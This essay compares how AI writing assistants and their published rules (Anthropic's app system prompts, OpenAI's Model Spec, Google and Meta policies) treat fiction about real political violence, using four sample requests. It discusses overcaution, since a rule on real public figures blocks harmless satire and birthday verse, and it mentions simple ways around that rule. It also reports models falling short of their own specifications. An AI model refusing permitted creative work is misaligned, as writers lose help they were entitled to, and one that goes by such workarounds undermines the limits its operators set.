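# AI writing tools and fiction about real political violence

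## What writers ask for and which rules apply

Writers have long made fiction out of political killings, and some now write it with general-purpose chatbots or AI writing tools, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that make these tools have to decide how their models should respond when a user asks for a story, poem or script about a real attack or about violence against a living politician.

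Four sample requests illustrate the range. The *historical scene* is a novel chapter that depicts an assassination from long ago, such as Abraham Lincoln's in 1865. The *satirical poem* is one in which a sitting leader dies violently. The *gunman's monologue* is a first-person story told by the perpetrator of a real attack last month, using the real names. The *invented plot* is a thriller in which a living, named politician secretly orders an attack. None of the four is a request for instructions, and a serious author could want any of them.

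They differ in several ways at once:

| Request | Is the person alive? | How recent is the event? | Did the violence happen? | Whose side is the narrator on? | Does the text state false facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical scene | No | Generations ago | Yes | The author's choice | Minor ones, such as made-up dialogue |
| Satirical poem | Yes | There is no event | No | Against the leader | None that a reader would believe |
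| Gunman's monologue | Often the gunman, perhaps some victims | Last month | Yes | The gunman's | Possibly, about motives and thoughts |
| Invented plot | Yes | Set in the present | No | Usually against the politician | Yes, an accusation of a grave crime |

Each test sorts these requests differently. A rule about living people rules out the poem and the plot, and also the monologue if the gunman or a survivor is alive. A rule about recent attacks rules out only the monologue. If the test is sympathy for the killer, the monologue is again the problem and the thriller is fine, since thrillers rarely present their conspirators as admirable. If the test is falsehood, the thriller is the worst of the four and the poem is the least objectionable, because nobody takes a poem for news.

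Small changes can also alter how a request should be treated. If John Wilkes Booth, Lincoln's killer, narrates the historical scene, it has the same narrator problem as the monologue, though readers are 160 years removed from the grief. No one will mistake the poem for a plan if the leader is crushed by a falling statue of himself, but they might if he is shot outside a named hotel next Friday, even if the poem rhymes. If the politician in the thriller is made up, the book is ordinary genre fiction.

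Real attacks keep supplying material for requests like the monologue. ABC News' *Assailant lunged at Democratic candidate for Ohio governor at fair, campaign says* (2026) lists recent cases including the attempt to kill Donald Trump at a Pennsylvania rally in 2024, the assassination of the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk in Utah in 2025 (soon the subject of AI-generated books) and another attempt on Trump at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner in April 2026. *The Return of Political Violence*, by the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe (2026), finds that violence is far below the levels of America's worst eras but that the trends strongly resemble how those eras began. Such cases are not confined to the United States. In October 2026 Australian police charged a driver with intentionally causing serious injury and with harming a federal official, according to PBS News' *Driver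 charged with intentionally injuring Australian federal lawmaker* (2026), though a charge does not establish guilt or a political motive. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users will receive requests for fiction about events like these while victims' funerals are still taking place and before any trial has begun.

### The law in outline

Some limits on such fiction are legal and apply whether or not the author uses AI. *Incitement* is speech that urges others to commit a crime; countries differ on how soon and how likely the crime must be for the speech to be an offence. A *true threat*, a term from US law, is a serious expression of intent to commit violence, and free-speech law does not protect it. *Glorification*, which means praising or celebrating violence or the people who commit it, is a crime in some countries but not others. *Defamation* is a false statement of fact about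 an identifiable person that damages their reputation. In the United States, a *public figure*, someone prominent in public life, must meet a harder test than a private person to win a defamation case.

These categories apply to some of the sample requests more than others. The monologue comes closest to glorification, because a killer who explains himself well can read as a hero even when the author intends the opposite. The invented plot raises the risk of defamation, and printing "a novel" on the cover may not remove it. The poem is not normally close to a true threat, but the version with the hotel and the date is closer. The categories barely apply to the historical scene unless its author uses it to call for someone to repeat the act.

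### Where a company can draw the line

A company can be stricter than the law through the model's training, the system prompt, separate filters, the usage policy and the review of accounts. These work differently, and some apply in one product but not in another.

**Training.** A company can write a *behaviour specification*, a published account of how its model should respond, and train the model towards it. The resulting inclination to write or decline is part of the model, so it is present in every product that uses the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), one such document, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, mostly prohibitions, apply everywhere, and neither developers nor users can lift them. OpenAI also sets the system rules but can vary them by product or by user characteristics such as age, so a teenager and an adult may get different answers to the same request. Developers'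 instructions rank next, followed by users' instructions. Guidelines rank last, and context can override them without an explicit instruction. A user who asks for a realistic pirate, for example, implicitly sets aside the guideline against swearing.

In practice, whether a tool will write violent fiction therefore depends largely on the rank of any rule against it. No explanation from a novelist will override a root-level rule, but a sentence of context might change a default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an example closer to satire, in which the model should generally roast users who ask for it, despite a lower-ranked policy against abuse. Unlike the leader in the satirical poem, however, those users have consented.

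The model may also depart from the document, so a published rule is good evidence of what a company wants but weaker evidence of what a user will get. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present. It says that training lags behind revisions, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and cannot cover every unusual case. It adds that a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead it astray elsewhere. Verse about the death of a prime minister is probably one of the unusual cases that training does not cover.

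**The system prompt.** This is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message in a given product. A company can change it overnight without retraining anything. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses it to draw a line that bears directly on all this: Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, both tell the model to avoid creative writing that involves real, named public figures. (The titles are German and Indonesian; the prompts themselves are in English.)

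These prompts apply to Claude's website and mobile apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to them "do not apply to the Claude API", the channel through which other companies' software sends text to a model and receives its answers. The published prompts are also incomplete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic publishes prompts for its consumer apps but not for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work. He also asked the model about a feature for ending abusive conversations that the published text no longer mentions. Its answer described detailed rules for the feature and attributed them to extra blocks of instructions, which vary with the features switched on. Willison concluded that crucial portions remain unpublished, though a model's account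 of its own instructions is not the strongest evidence.

**Separate filters** are programs outside the model that check what goes in and what comes out. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that automated tools look for harmful content in ChatGPT prompts, answers and uploaded files. This usually leads to a warning or a blocked response, and OpenAI may also stop the user from sharing the conversation. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections against severe harms that nobody can switch off, and filters that developers can adjust for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Google's *Safety settings* says the adjustable filters are off by default, and gives a writer of video game dialogue as an example of a developer who might allow more "dangerous" content.

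On the "block few" setting, Google's hate-speech filter blocks only text with a high *probability* of being hate speech. This kind of filter sorts text into categories and has no obvious way to account for a hateful line being spoken by a fictional villain.

Filters can also redirect a request or add a reminder instead of blocking it. Anthropic's safeguards send queries on some topics from its Fable models to a different model, so a writer can get an answer from a model they didn't choose. Classifiers can also trigger reminders to the model in the middle of a conversation. In a statement quoted in the prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic says the rerouting will sometimes catch harmless requests, and puts the average at under 5 percent of sessions. The statement gives cybersecurity as an example of a sensitive topic and does not mention fiction.

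Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to users of its own apps, developers who build on its models and those developers' customers. It forbids promoting violence against individuals. It also bans impersonating real people, except in clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction. That exception applies only to impersonation, so an author accused of promoting violence could not simply point to it. Anthropic also states that a real-time block does not by itself mean a user has broken the policy, and this would apply to a novelist whose chapter the software stops halfway.

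**Account review.** This comes last and reaches furthest beyond the text. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag activity and human reviewers who then look at the context, because the systems may detect a worrying signal without identifying the user's intent. The reviewers assess whether the user broke the rules and might commit violence, then dismiss the case or pass it on for closer review. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI closes all of the user's accounts, and the user can appeal. OpenAI also refers people to law enforcement when it thinks this is appropriate.

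Account review can draw on facts that the model lacks. OpenAI points out that a model answering a request rarely has full information about the user's situation, intent or plans for the text. A novelist and someone planning a shooting could make the same request for a gunman's monologue. If anything distinguishes them, it is likely to be what else they have typed over days or weeks, and a rule that covers only the requested story cannot take that into account.

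### Why the same model gives different answers

If a comedian asks for the satirical poem in the Claude app, the model will probably offer something else, because Anthropic's consumer prompt instructs it to avoid creative writing about real public figures. The comedian might then try a comedy-writing site that runs on the same model through the API. That site uses its own prompt instead of Anthropic's, and it may well describe the site's users as writers of political satire about real people. The model has the same training and the usage policy still applies, but the model no longer has the instruction most likely to have stopped the poem.

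Developers can also make the rules stricter. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests that they add safety filters, restrict customers to a limited set of prompts and suspend those who repeatedly break the rules. A homework helper for schools with these safeguards might refuse even the historical scene. OpenAI says it wants to give developers broad latitude, on the theory that those whose rules are too strict will lose customers to competitors.

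A claim that "Claude refuses" or "ChatGPT will write it" doesn't mean much without the product, the date and, ideally, the system prompt. Researchers who test models through an API are often testing something different from what subscribers see in the app, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

### Three views of where the line belongs

People who think about these requests tend to take one of three positions. The first is that assistants should leave living public figures out of fiction. This permits the historical scene but rules out the poem, the invented plot, and the monologue if it names anyone living. The rule is easy to state and fairly easy for a model to apply, but it also rules out most political satire.

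The second position is to judge a text by how it treats the violence. The test is whether the monologue is an attempt to understand the gunman or presents him as a model, and whether the poem mocks the leader's vanity or mainly presents the bloodshed as entertainment. This is closer to how an editor reads, and it requires a machine to exercise an editor's judgement millions of times a day. It is less useful for the invented plot, where the violence may be handled tastefully and the problem is the accusation.

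The third view is that assistants should write whatever the law allows. They would then fulfil all four requests unless the text amounted to a true threat, incitement or defamation, or to glorification where that is a crime. An assistant might therefore write the same monologue for a user in one country but not for a user in another.

The parties disagree partly about facts. If stories about attacks make further attacks more likely, the case for a strict rule is strong. If they don't, a strict rule would prevent a good deal of literature for no benefit. The parties also disagree about how well a model can tell satire from celebration, and about who should be held responsible when software writes a false accusation at a person's request. Finally, they disagree about what an assistant is. Someone who regards it as a kind of word processor will find it absurd that it has views about a poem,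 while someone who regards it as a publisher will see turning down a manuscript as an ordinary part of the job.

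## The view that assistants should leave living public figures out of fiction

The clearest written version of this view is one sentence in the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude apps. In the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic says the model gladly writes about invented characters but "avoids writing content involving real, named public figures". The model also "avoids persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures".

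The rule on public figures doesn't mention violence or whether the person is alive, so read literally it covers Lincoln as well as any serving president. Its verb, "avoids", is milder than the "NEVER" Anthropic uses elsewhere in the prompt for sexual content about children, or the flat "does not" for reproducing song lyrics. "Avoids" suggests a strong default with some exceptions, but Anthropic lists none. The rule also refers to "content", while the part about fictional characters refers to "creative content". Taken alone, that wording would rule out even a short biography of a senator. Anthropic almost certainly doesn't intend this, because the same prompt lets the model discuss almost any topic factually.

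### How the clause developed

The October 2024 prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5 had no such rule. It listed creative writing with "mild violence or tasteful romance" among the sensitive tasks the model should help with, unless the user expressed an explicit intent to harm. The prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from February 2025, included the rule. The part about quotes then covered "real public people or offices", so it would also have applied to a made-up statement from a ministry.

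The Sonnet 3.7 prompt also had a sentence against graphic sexual, violent or illegal creative writing. By the autumn of 2025, in the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic had dropped that sentence but kept the one about public figures.

The wording has barely changed since. Anthropic's April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 still had it as two sentences. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (Russian for "Claude Fable 5 system prompts", 2026), dated 9 June, joins them into one. The September version only adds a note that separate rules cover drawing characters. The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November, which mentions Claude Fable 5.2, keeps the clause. Anthropic has carried it from model to model for well over a year, so Fable 5.2's own prompt probably has it too.

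### The case for the rule

Anthropic gives no reason for the clause in any of these prompts, though it explains some of its other rules. In the September section on drawing famous characters, for example, it notes that a character is protected on its own and works through a request for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi shared a critique of the Fable 5 prompt that includes the complaint "Rules ship without their reasons". Fable itself wrote the critique, which makes it an odd authority, but the complaint is fair about the public-figures clause.

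The closest thing to a stated reason for this view is a general point about rules. In its constitution for Claude, the behaviour specification it published in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that firm rules are predictable and make a model harder to manipulate. That applies well here, because a user can give many reasons why a murder scene is harmless, and the model can't check them, but none of them changes whether the senator in the scene is a real person. The model only needs to recognise a name, which is much easier than deciding whether a monologue glorifies its speaker.

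The other arguments are inferences about the rule's benefits, the most obvious of which is legal. A model that writes no invented scenes about real politicians will not invent crimes for them in a story, so the rule removes most of the defamation risk in fiction, though not the risk from false statements in factual answers. Some circumstantial evidence supports a legal motive. Willison noticed that the September prompt's long passage on song lyrics appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. If he is right, lawsuits influence the prompt, but it would still be a guess that fear of defamation claims produced this clause.

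False quotation is a related worry. A novelist knows that a speech in chapter nine is made up, but someone who sees a screenshot of the page may not. The label "fiction" is easily lost when people copy text, and a model cannot predict where its text will end up. Anthropic has stated a similar concern for a different rule. Its usage policy bans content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or official, including fabricated statements. The part of the clause about persuasive text with invented quotes is close to that ban and easier to defend than the rest. Someone who wants assistants to write political satire could accept that part without giving up much.

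Leaving living public figures out of fiction also helps an assistant treat political parties equally. A model that decides case by case will eventually write a poem about the comic death of one party's leader and decline the same poem about her rival, and someone will post the two answers side by side. A rule against both poems also fits the rest of the prompt, in which Anthropic asks the model to make the best case for political positions it disagrees with and to be cautious about sharing its own opinions.

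Finally, the writer can invent someone. Many thrillers have made-up presidents, and few readers think less of the books for it. If an invented character works nearly as well as a real person, even a modest risk may be enough to justify the rule.

### What a rule about names catches and misses

Taken literally, the rule bars much that few people would object to, including praise as well as mockery. It covers a birthday verse for a prime minister and a sketch in which two party leaders get stuck in a lift, because both are creative content about real, named public figures. Under the rule, a model may write a persuasive essay in favour of a minister's tax plan but should avoid writing a limerick about the minister.

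Anthropic has retreated from a similar rule before. In its *Usage policy update* from August 2025, the company explained that it was relaxing its broad restrictions on political content because users had told it that this "blanket approach" also hindered legitimate work, such as policy research, civics teaching and political writing. It switched to banning uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. The same argument seems to apply to satire, and it is fairly strong because it is Anthropic's own. But Anthropic kept the clause about public figures, which was already in the app prompt by then.

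The rule is also easy to get around. A user can describe a president's haircut, catchphrases and golf courses without giving a name. Anthropic closed this gap for cartoon characters in September by telling the model to treat a description that clearly identifies a known character as if it named the character. It gave no such instruction for politicians. A user can also ask for a story about an invented senator and then replace the name in a word processor. This workaround is a serious problem if the aim is to keep violent stories about real people out of circulation, but it matters less if the aim is to protect Anthropic, since the user and not Claude would have attached the story to a real person.

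The clause doesn't protect private people. Suppose a gunman shoots a senator and a member of her staff. Under the clause, the model should avoid a story about the senator, who has a press office and a public record to counter any fiction. But the clause doesn't cover the staff member, whom most readers would know only from the story. US defamation law, by contrast, protects private people more than public figures.

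The clause also doesn't mention the dead. Anthropic set a cut-off date for song lyrics and poems, allowing works first published before 1929, so it could have set one here. The natural fix is to limit the rule to the living, as the view in this section does. That matches the usual position in English and American law, where nobody can defame the dead. But it has the unpleasant consequence that a politician who is assassinated becomes available as material the same day, while one who survives an attempt stays off limits. A waiting period after a death would help, though any length would be arbitrary.

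Another difficulty is that the test, which was supposed to be easy to apply, works best for people who have been famous for years and worst in the weeks after an attack. According to the September prompt, Fable 5.1's reliable knowledge ends in June 2026. If a previously unknown man shot at a minister that October, the model could not recognize his name as real unless it searched the web or the user explained. It might treat him as an invented character and write the monologue.

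### How it fits with Anthropic's usage policy and constitution

Anthropic's usage policy took effect in its current form on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. It forbids users to incite or promote terrorism or violent extremism, or to promote any act of violence or intimidation against individuals or groups. It also forbids celebrating the suffering of individuals and glorifying or trivialising graphic violence. These rules restrict what a text does, regardless of whether its target is famous or alive.

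Anthropic's policy is also too broad. It forbids humiliating individuals, which is a large part of the purpose of political satire, and a strict reader could find that much black comedy trivialises graphic violence. The exemption for fiction covers only impersonation. Most novels are probably still allowed, because Anthropic says the policy is about how people use its products and aims to prevent real-world harm, and an author who writes a murderer's lines isn't normally promoting murder.

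The public-figures clause, unlike the policy, does not apply to the API. It would be strange for Anthropic to let other companies' software produce fiction about living politicians if it thought such fiction was dangerous in itself. One could reply that a developer knows its audience and takes on some responsibility, while the Claude app serves anyone who signs up. Even so, the clause looks more like a rule for Anthropic's own products than a judgement about harm.

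The constitution, by contrast, mostly explains reasons and leaves the model to use judgement, with firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Under its guidance on creative work, the model should weigh the value of helping against the possible harm. Its example is a writer who wants a realistic portrayal of a crime, where someone could misuse the information. That danger is small in the four sample requests, none of which is for instructions. The harm would have to be of another kind, such as damaging someone's reputation or encouraging an admirer of the gunman.

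The three documents can operate together. Under the constitution, the model should follow a business's restrictions when there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, even an unstated one, and Anthropic counts as such a business when it runs its own app. So a model that declines the satirical poem there violates neither the constitution nor the usage policy. But the documents are not consistent about violent fiction. The clause allows a gloating story about the torture of an invented senator, which may well break the usage policy, and rules out the birthday verse, which the policy probably allows. Anthropic prefers to give its model reasons, but it has left this rule unexplained for more than a year and a half.

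### The four requests

The table shows where each document points. The last column is an estimate, since weighing does not produce a fixed answer.

| Request | Clause as written | Clause limited to the living | Usage policy | Constitution's weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical scene | Avoid | Write | Allowed, unless it promotes violence | Write |
| Satirical poem | Avoid | Avoid | Depends on whether it promotes violence or celebrates suffering | Probably write, if plainly a joke |
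| Gunman's monologue | Avoid if it names a public figure | Avoid if it names a living public figure | Depends on how it treats the attack | Uncertain |
| Invented plot | Avoid | Avoid | At risk as a false story about a real person | Probably suggest an invented politician |

The case for the rule is strongest when the plot is invented. The usage policy separately forbids conspiratorial narratives meant to target an individual, and a thriller in which a real minister orders a bombing could be one, depending on the author's intent. Using a fictional minister avoids the problem with little loss to the book.

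A novelist should be able to get help with a historical scene such as Lincoln's assassination at Ford's Theatre, which the clause would plainly be wrong to forbid if read literally. Defenders of the rule would do better to concede this than to argue that Lincoln needs protecting. Limiting the rule to living people is enough to fix the problem.

Whether the clause on public figures covers the gunman's monologue depends on who the gunman is and whom he names. If he was unknown before the attack, it isn't clear that he counts as a public figure, and the private victims don't. Changing the names would satisfy the clause in any case, but another instruction in the same prompt would still apply. Under it, the model may decline to argue for very extreme positions, such as targeted political violence. In the April version, Anthropic made clear that this covered "persuasive creative or intellectual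 content". So for this request, Anthropic's own prompt already relies partly on a test of how the text treats the violence. The model could decline a monologue that makes a good case for the killing even if every name is invented, but it might accept a confused and self-pitying one.

The rule is hardest to defend for the satirical poem. The version with the falling statue accuses the leader of nothing and threatens nobody. Anthropic has grounds to stop the version with the hotel and the date under its usage policy's ban on promoting violence or intimidation, without any rule about public figures. Inventing a character does not help the comedian much, because the joke works only if readers recognise the leader, and if they do, the invented name protects him from very little.

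## The view that the treatment of the violence should decide

The second view lets the comedian name the leader and the novelist name the gunman. It rules out text that praises violence, urges it or helps someone commit it. A chapter in which John Wilkes Booth shoots Lincoln and boasts about it depicts the killing, but it would endorse it if it were written to persuade readers that Booth was right and that someone should follow his example. Most fiction readers already make this distinction. Shakespeare gave Brutus respectable reasons for stabbing Caesar, and audiences don't usually think the play endorses assassination.

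The *Model Spec* of 27 October (OpenAI, 2025) contains an unusually detailed version of this view. None of its rules on violent extremism, crime, gore or abuse depends on whether the person in the text is real or alive.

OpenAI has since reorganised its Model Spec around five values, one of which is minimising harm, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the company's red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. He regrets one demotion, but it concerns the side effects of a model's actions, not stories. OpenAI's release note, reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions changes to "some behavioral defaults". So the root rules from 2025 are probably still much the same, while the rules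 that users can override are more likely to have changed.

### OpenAI's rules on violence

Five of the 2025 rules matter for the sample requests:

| Rule | Level | Who can override it | What it means for a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent extremism | Root | Nobody | No praise, endorsement or aid for violent extremist agendas |
| Illicit behaviour | Root | Nobody | No encouragement of crimes and no practical help with them |
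| Transforming the user's text | Root | Nobody | The model may translate or tidy some text it would not write itself |
| Extreme gore | System | OpenAI only | Allowed in artistic, historical and similar contexts |
| Abuse | User | Developers and users, if they say so explicitly | Harsh mockery is allowed on request |

The model must not create content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence". This rule is narrower than a ban on praising violence because it applies only where there is an extremist agenda. A man who shoots a mayor over a planning dispute may not have one, and many attackers leave behind muddled ideas that are hard to call an agenda. The rule doesn't define the term, so the model has to classify a page of grievances without a definition.

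OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour covers some of what its extremism rule leaves out. It forbids the model to encourage or promote crimes, so it applies to a text that urges readers to shoot the mayor, whether or not the text expresses an ideology. How the rule applies also depends on what the user has revealed. In OpenAI's example, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who merely asks, but not for someone who says he is building the bomb. By the same logic, the model could write a poem about a minister's death for one user and decline to write it for another who says he hopes it will inspire violence.

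If the user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the text, the model should normally assume good intentions and write it. OpenAI also tells the model never to ask about intent to decide whether to refuse, so novelists should not have to prove their profession.

OpenAI bans extreme gore in text as well as images, except in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" where such material is appropriate. Developers and users cannot override the ban, but a novelist rarely needs to, since a plainly literary chapter falls under the exception.

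According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025, under which the assistant should also refuse violent immersive roleplay. A sixteen-year-old could probably still get a short story about an assassination, but not a long roleplay in which the chatbot plays the assassin and the teenager plays the lookout.

By default, the model avoids gratuitous abuse of individuals. In OpenAI's example, when a user grumbles about a colleague's slow typing, the model sympathises without insulting the colleague. A user can override this default by requesting abuse, such as a savage poem about a prime minister. The separate root-level ban on hateful content still applies, so the poem can mock the prime minister's vanity but not his religion.

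A novelist can paste in a speech she has written for a killer and have the model translate it, summarise it or correct its grammar. The model may do this even when the result is what OpenAI calls restricted or sensitive content. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text and a new form of it adds little risk. But the model must not add new disallowed material, fill in missing parts, or find a real gunman's manifesto from a title or a link, even for a good cause.

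A permission is odd at root level, where most rules are prohibitions. Read literally, the rule would prevent developers from switching the permission off, even in a children's homework app, which OpenAI can hardly intend. It is also unclear where polishing ends. A novelist might type "make this speech flow better" or "make it more convincing" without noticing that the first calls for a paraphrase and the second for new argument.

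### Fiction is missing from the extremism rule

The extremism rule allows "critical, discouraging, or factual discussions" from an objective point of view, in contexts like news reporting, historical analysis or education. Unlike the gore rule, it doesn't mention fiction or art. On a literal reading, an author has more freedom to describe the wounds an assassin causes than to explain his thinking, even though explaining it is the reason to write most serious novels about assassins.

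The omission may not mean much, since the word "like" suggests that the list is incomplete. And a story that depicts a fanatic without praising him doesn't break the rule, so it needs no exception. That answer works well for a thriller with an obvious villain.

This view is a weaker answer for a sympathetic killer who tells his own story. His account is neither objective nor discouraging, and he praises his cause because he believes in it. OpenAI bans creating *content* that offers such praise, which could mean the message of the whole work or the words on the page. The model may write him if the ban refers to the message, but otherwise writing him breaks a rule that no novelist, developer or system prompt can override.

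OpenAI's examples point towards the stricter reading. The model must refuse to write a recruiting pamphlet for ISIS, even with a disclaimer in front. It may quote a line of propaganda for a user who wants to learn why it is harmful, but only if it labels the line and explains what is wrong with it. First-person fiction normally has no such commentary, because narrators rarely stop to explain why their own language is dehumanising.

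However, none of the examples under this rule is a request for a story. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples in the 2026 version have "overdetermined answers" and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The example of the ISIS pamphlet has the same weakness, because almost any rule about violence would forbid writing one.

OpenAI tells its models to follow the spirit of its instructions as well as the letter, so it would be sensible for a model to consider the rule's purpose, which is presumably to avoid supplying recruiters and agitators. One way to do that is to ask whether the killer's speech would still work if someone posted it online without the story. A page in which the gunman dwells on an unpaid fine, his mother's illness and a slight that he probably imagined would be much less effective as a leaflet than three polished paragraphs on why everyone in the minister's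 party deserves to die, whatever novel surrounds them. This test isn't OpenAI's, but it fits both the pamphlet and the propaganda examples, and it allows a narrator whom the reader pities.

### Google's and Meta's rules

Google comes closer to mentioning fiction explicitly. Its policy guidelines for the Gemini app say the model should avoid inciting violence against individuals or groups. They also cover gratuitous or sensational violence, "whether real or fictional", though Google says it takes artistic, educational and documentary purposes into account. Google's December 2024 prohibited-use policy for generative AI bans using its tools to facilitate violent extremism or incitement, but allows exceptions for artistic reasons. Neither document restricts the use of real names in itself, although the policy forbids impersonating someone to deceive.

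Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models puts more weight on the user's purpose. It forbids content intended to incite or promote violence, and it has no exception for art. Most novelists don't need one, since they don't intend to promote violence. The policy also explicitly bans defamatory content, which matters for the invented plot. But people can download Llama and run it on their own computers, where Meta cannot see what they write. For those users, the policy is a licence term that does not stop a story partway through.

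Both companies therefore sit nearer to OpenAI than to the public-figures clause in Anthropic's apps. So does Anthropic's own usage policy.

### The case for judging the treatment

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) gives the company's general reason, that people should be free "to explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, repeat the commitment to exploring, debating and creating. A rule that blocks a birthday verse for a prime minister is a fair example of an arbitrary restriction. Judging a text by how it treats violence allows the verse without also allowing a pamphlet.

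This view also permits the kind of book that people later teach in universities. Don DeLillo's novel *Libra* (1988) imagines the life of Lee Harvey Oswald, who shot John F. Kennedy, largely from the inside. Oswald's widow, who was alive when the novel came out, is a character. An assistant that avoided writing about living people would have had to leave her out or decline to help with the book, even though the novel doesn't advocate assassination.

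The view also avoids the main gaps in the names rule. It gives a reason to question a stirring manifesto even if the movement is invented, it covers private victims as well as famous ones, and it still works when the model has no information about the gunman.

### When depiction looks like endorsement

The main objection is that a machine, and often a human, cannot reliably tell satire from sincere support for violence. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) recommends that poor Irish families sell their babies as food, and Swift never says that he is joking. Readers recognise the satire because nobody could mean it. Satire about killing politicians is harder to recognise because some people do want to kill them. A comedian and someone who wants to hurt a minister could write the same poem cheering as he falls down the stairs.

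Unlike an assistant, readers of a published book also know who wrote it and can read all of it. How a work treats violence depends on the whole work, and an assistant often sees only one page. In *Assassins*, the 1990 musical by Stephen Sondheim and John Weidman, Booth sings a justification of Lincoln's murder, and a balladeer answers him in the same song. A writer working on that scene might ask an assistant for Booth's part first and the balladeer's later, in which case the first text would contain only the justification.

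I don't think defenders of this view can deny any of that, but they can reply that few requests are borderline. Most people who want a scene with an assassin want suspense, and most jokes about politicians are obviously jokes. A rule that is vague in borderline cases may still work better than a clear rule that gets whole categories of writing wrong.

The model can also comply in part. According to its release notes, OpenAI changed how the model should refuse in September 2025, adopting a style it calls "safe completion" that is meant to be more helpful and more open about where the limits are. When a user asks for an explicit sex scene, the *Model Spec* has the model explain that it can't be explicit and write a milder version. The equivalent for the gunman's monologue would be to have him justify the violence to himself in a way that doesn't persuade the reader.

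That reply deals with the safety worry better than the artistic one. Brutus is a better character because the audience half agrees with him. If a model always makes the killer's reasoning collapse by the last paragraph, it will write worse fiction, and its users will learn to recognise the pattern. Still, a novelist can revise a tame monologue more easily than write one from scratch.

The reply is even weaker on equal treatment of political parties, because the model would still judge the tone of each poem separately. That is the best reason to prefer the names rule in a product where political neutrality matters more than literature.

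### How the four requests fare

The rules clearly allow the historical scene, because the gore rule has exceptions for history and art, and a third-person account of Ford's Theatre contains no praise for anyone. If Booth narrates, the age of the crime isn't enough to make the scene acceptable, because his cause has had modern admirers. Timothy McVeigh was wearing a T-shirt with Booth's words on it when police arrested him after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. But a vain, theatrical Booth who expects applause and doesn't get it is well within the rules.

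OpenAI's rules also allow the satirical poem with the falling statue. The comedian's request overrides the default against abuse, and the poem doesn't encourage a crime, because nobody can plan for a statue to fall at a given moment. The rules are looser here than the view that the treatment should decide. They might allow a poem that simply revels in the leader's blood, since it serves no extremist agenda and may not be gory enough to count as extreme, but a critic who judges the treatment would object to it. The rules don't allow the version with the hotel and the date, because it reads as encouragement of a particular crime, and no user can override the rule against that.

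The gunman's monologue is the hard case, for the reasons above. A confused, self-justifying narrator should be acceptable and a persuasive manifesto should not, but there is a lot of room for disagreement about cases in between. The test also doesn't cover timing. A monologue that passes would pass even on the day of the funeral, when the victims' families might find even a careful one unbearable. Anyone who thinks timing matters would need a second rule to address it.

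The invented plot can pass this test and still defame the minister. OpenAI lists "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the risks it wants to reduce, but as an error the model might make, and here the user asked for the falsehood. OpenAI also says that root rules exist partly to stop models from breaking the law, so defamation law might apply through those rules.

### Whether models follow the written rules

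A test that relies on judgement is only as good as the model's judgement, and the evidence on that is fairly thin. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own published guidelines. Its software extracted each statement, generated prompts to elicit the behaviour it described, and had the developer's own evaluator models grade the answers. A company's model should at least satisfy the company's own rules when the company's own model is the grader, but the study still found gaps of up to 20 percent.

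That figure is the worst case and covers all kinds of behaviour, so it isn't an error rate for violent fiction. The models are also more than a year old. OpenAI has since built its own test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes it as a suite for measuring how well models follow the *Model Spec*. OpenAI knows better than outsiders what each rule is meant to say, but it also has more reason to want a good score.

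Automated grading is harder for fiction because the grader must also distinguish depiction from endorsement. A grader that treats a sympathetic narrator as an endorsement will mark an acceptable story as a violation, while one that allows anything a character says will pass propaganda written as dialogue.

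## The view that assistants should write whatever the law allows

In most democracies, a novelist doesn't need permission to write a story in which a gunman shoots a prime minister. People who believe assistants should write whatever the law allows think she should have the same freedom when she writes it with an assistant. Courts and legislatures would decide which texts are illegal, and the writer and her readers would settle questions of taste. The company that makes the assistant would no longer have to decide whether a sympathetic portrayal of a killer amounts to praise for killing, because a story can be sympathetic, tasteless or cruel and still be lawful.

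Few organisations hold exactly this view. The closest are free-speech groups, which worry mostly about who controls political opinion, and the company that makes the Grok chatbot.

### The human-rights argument

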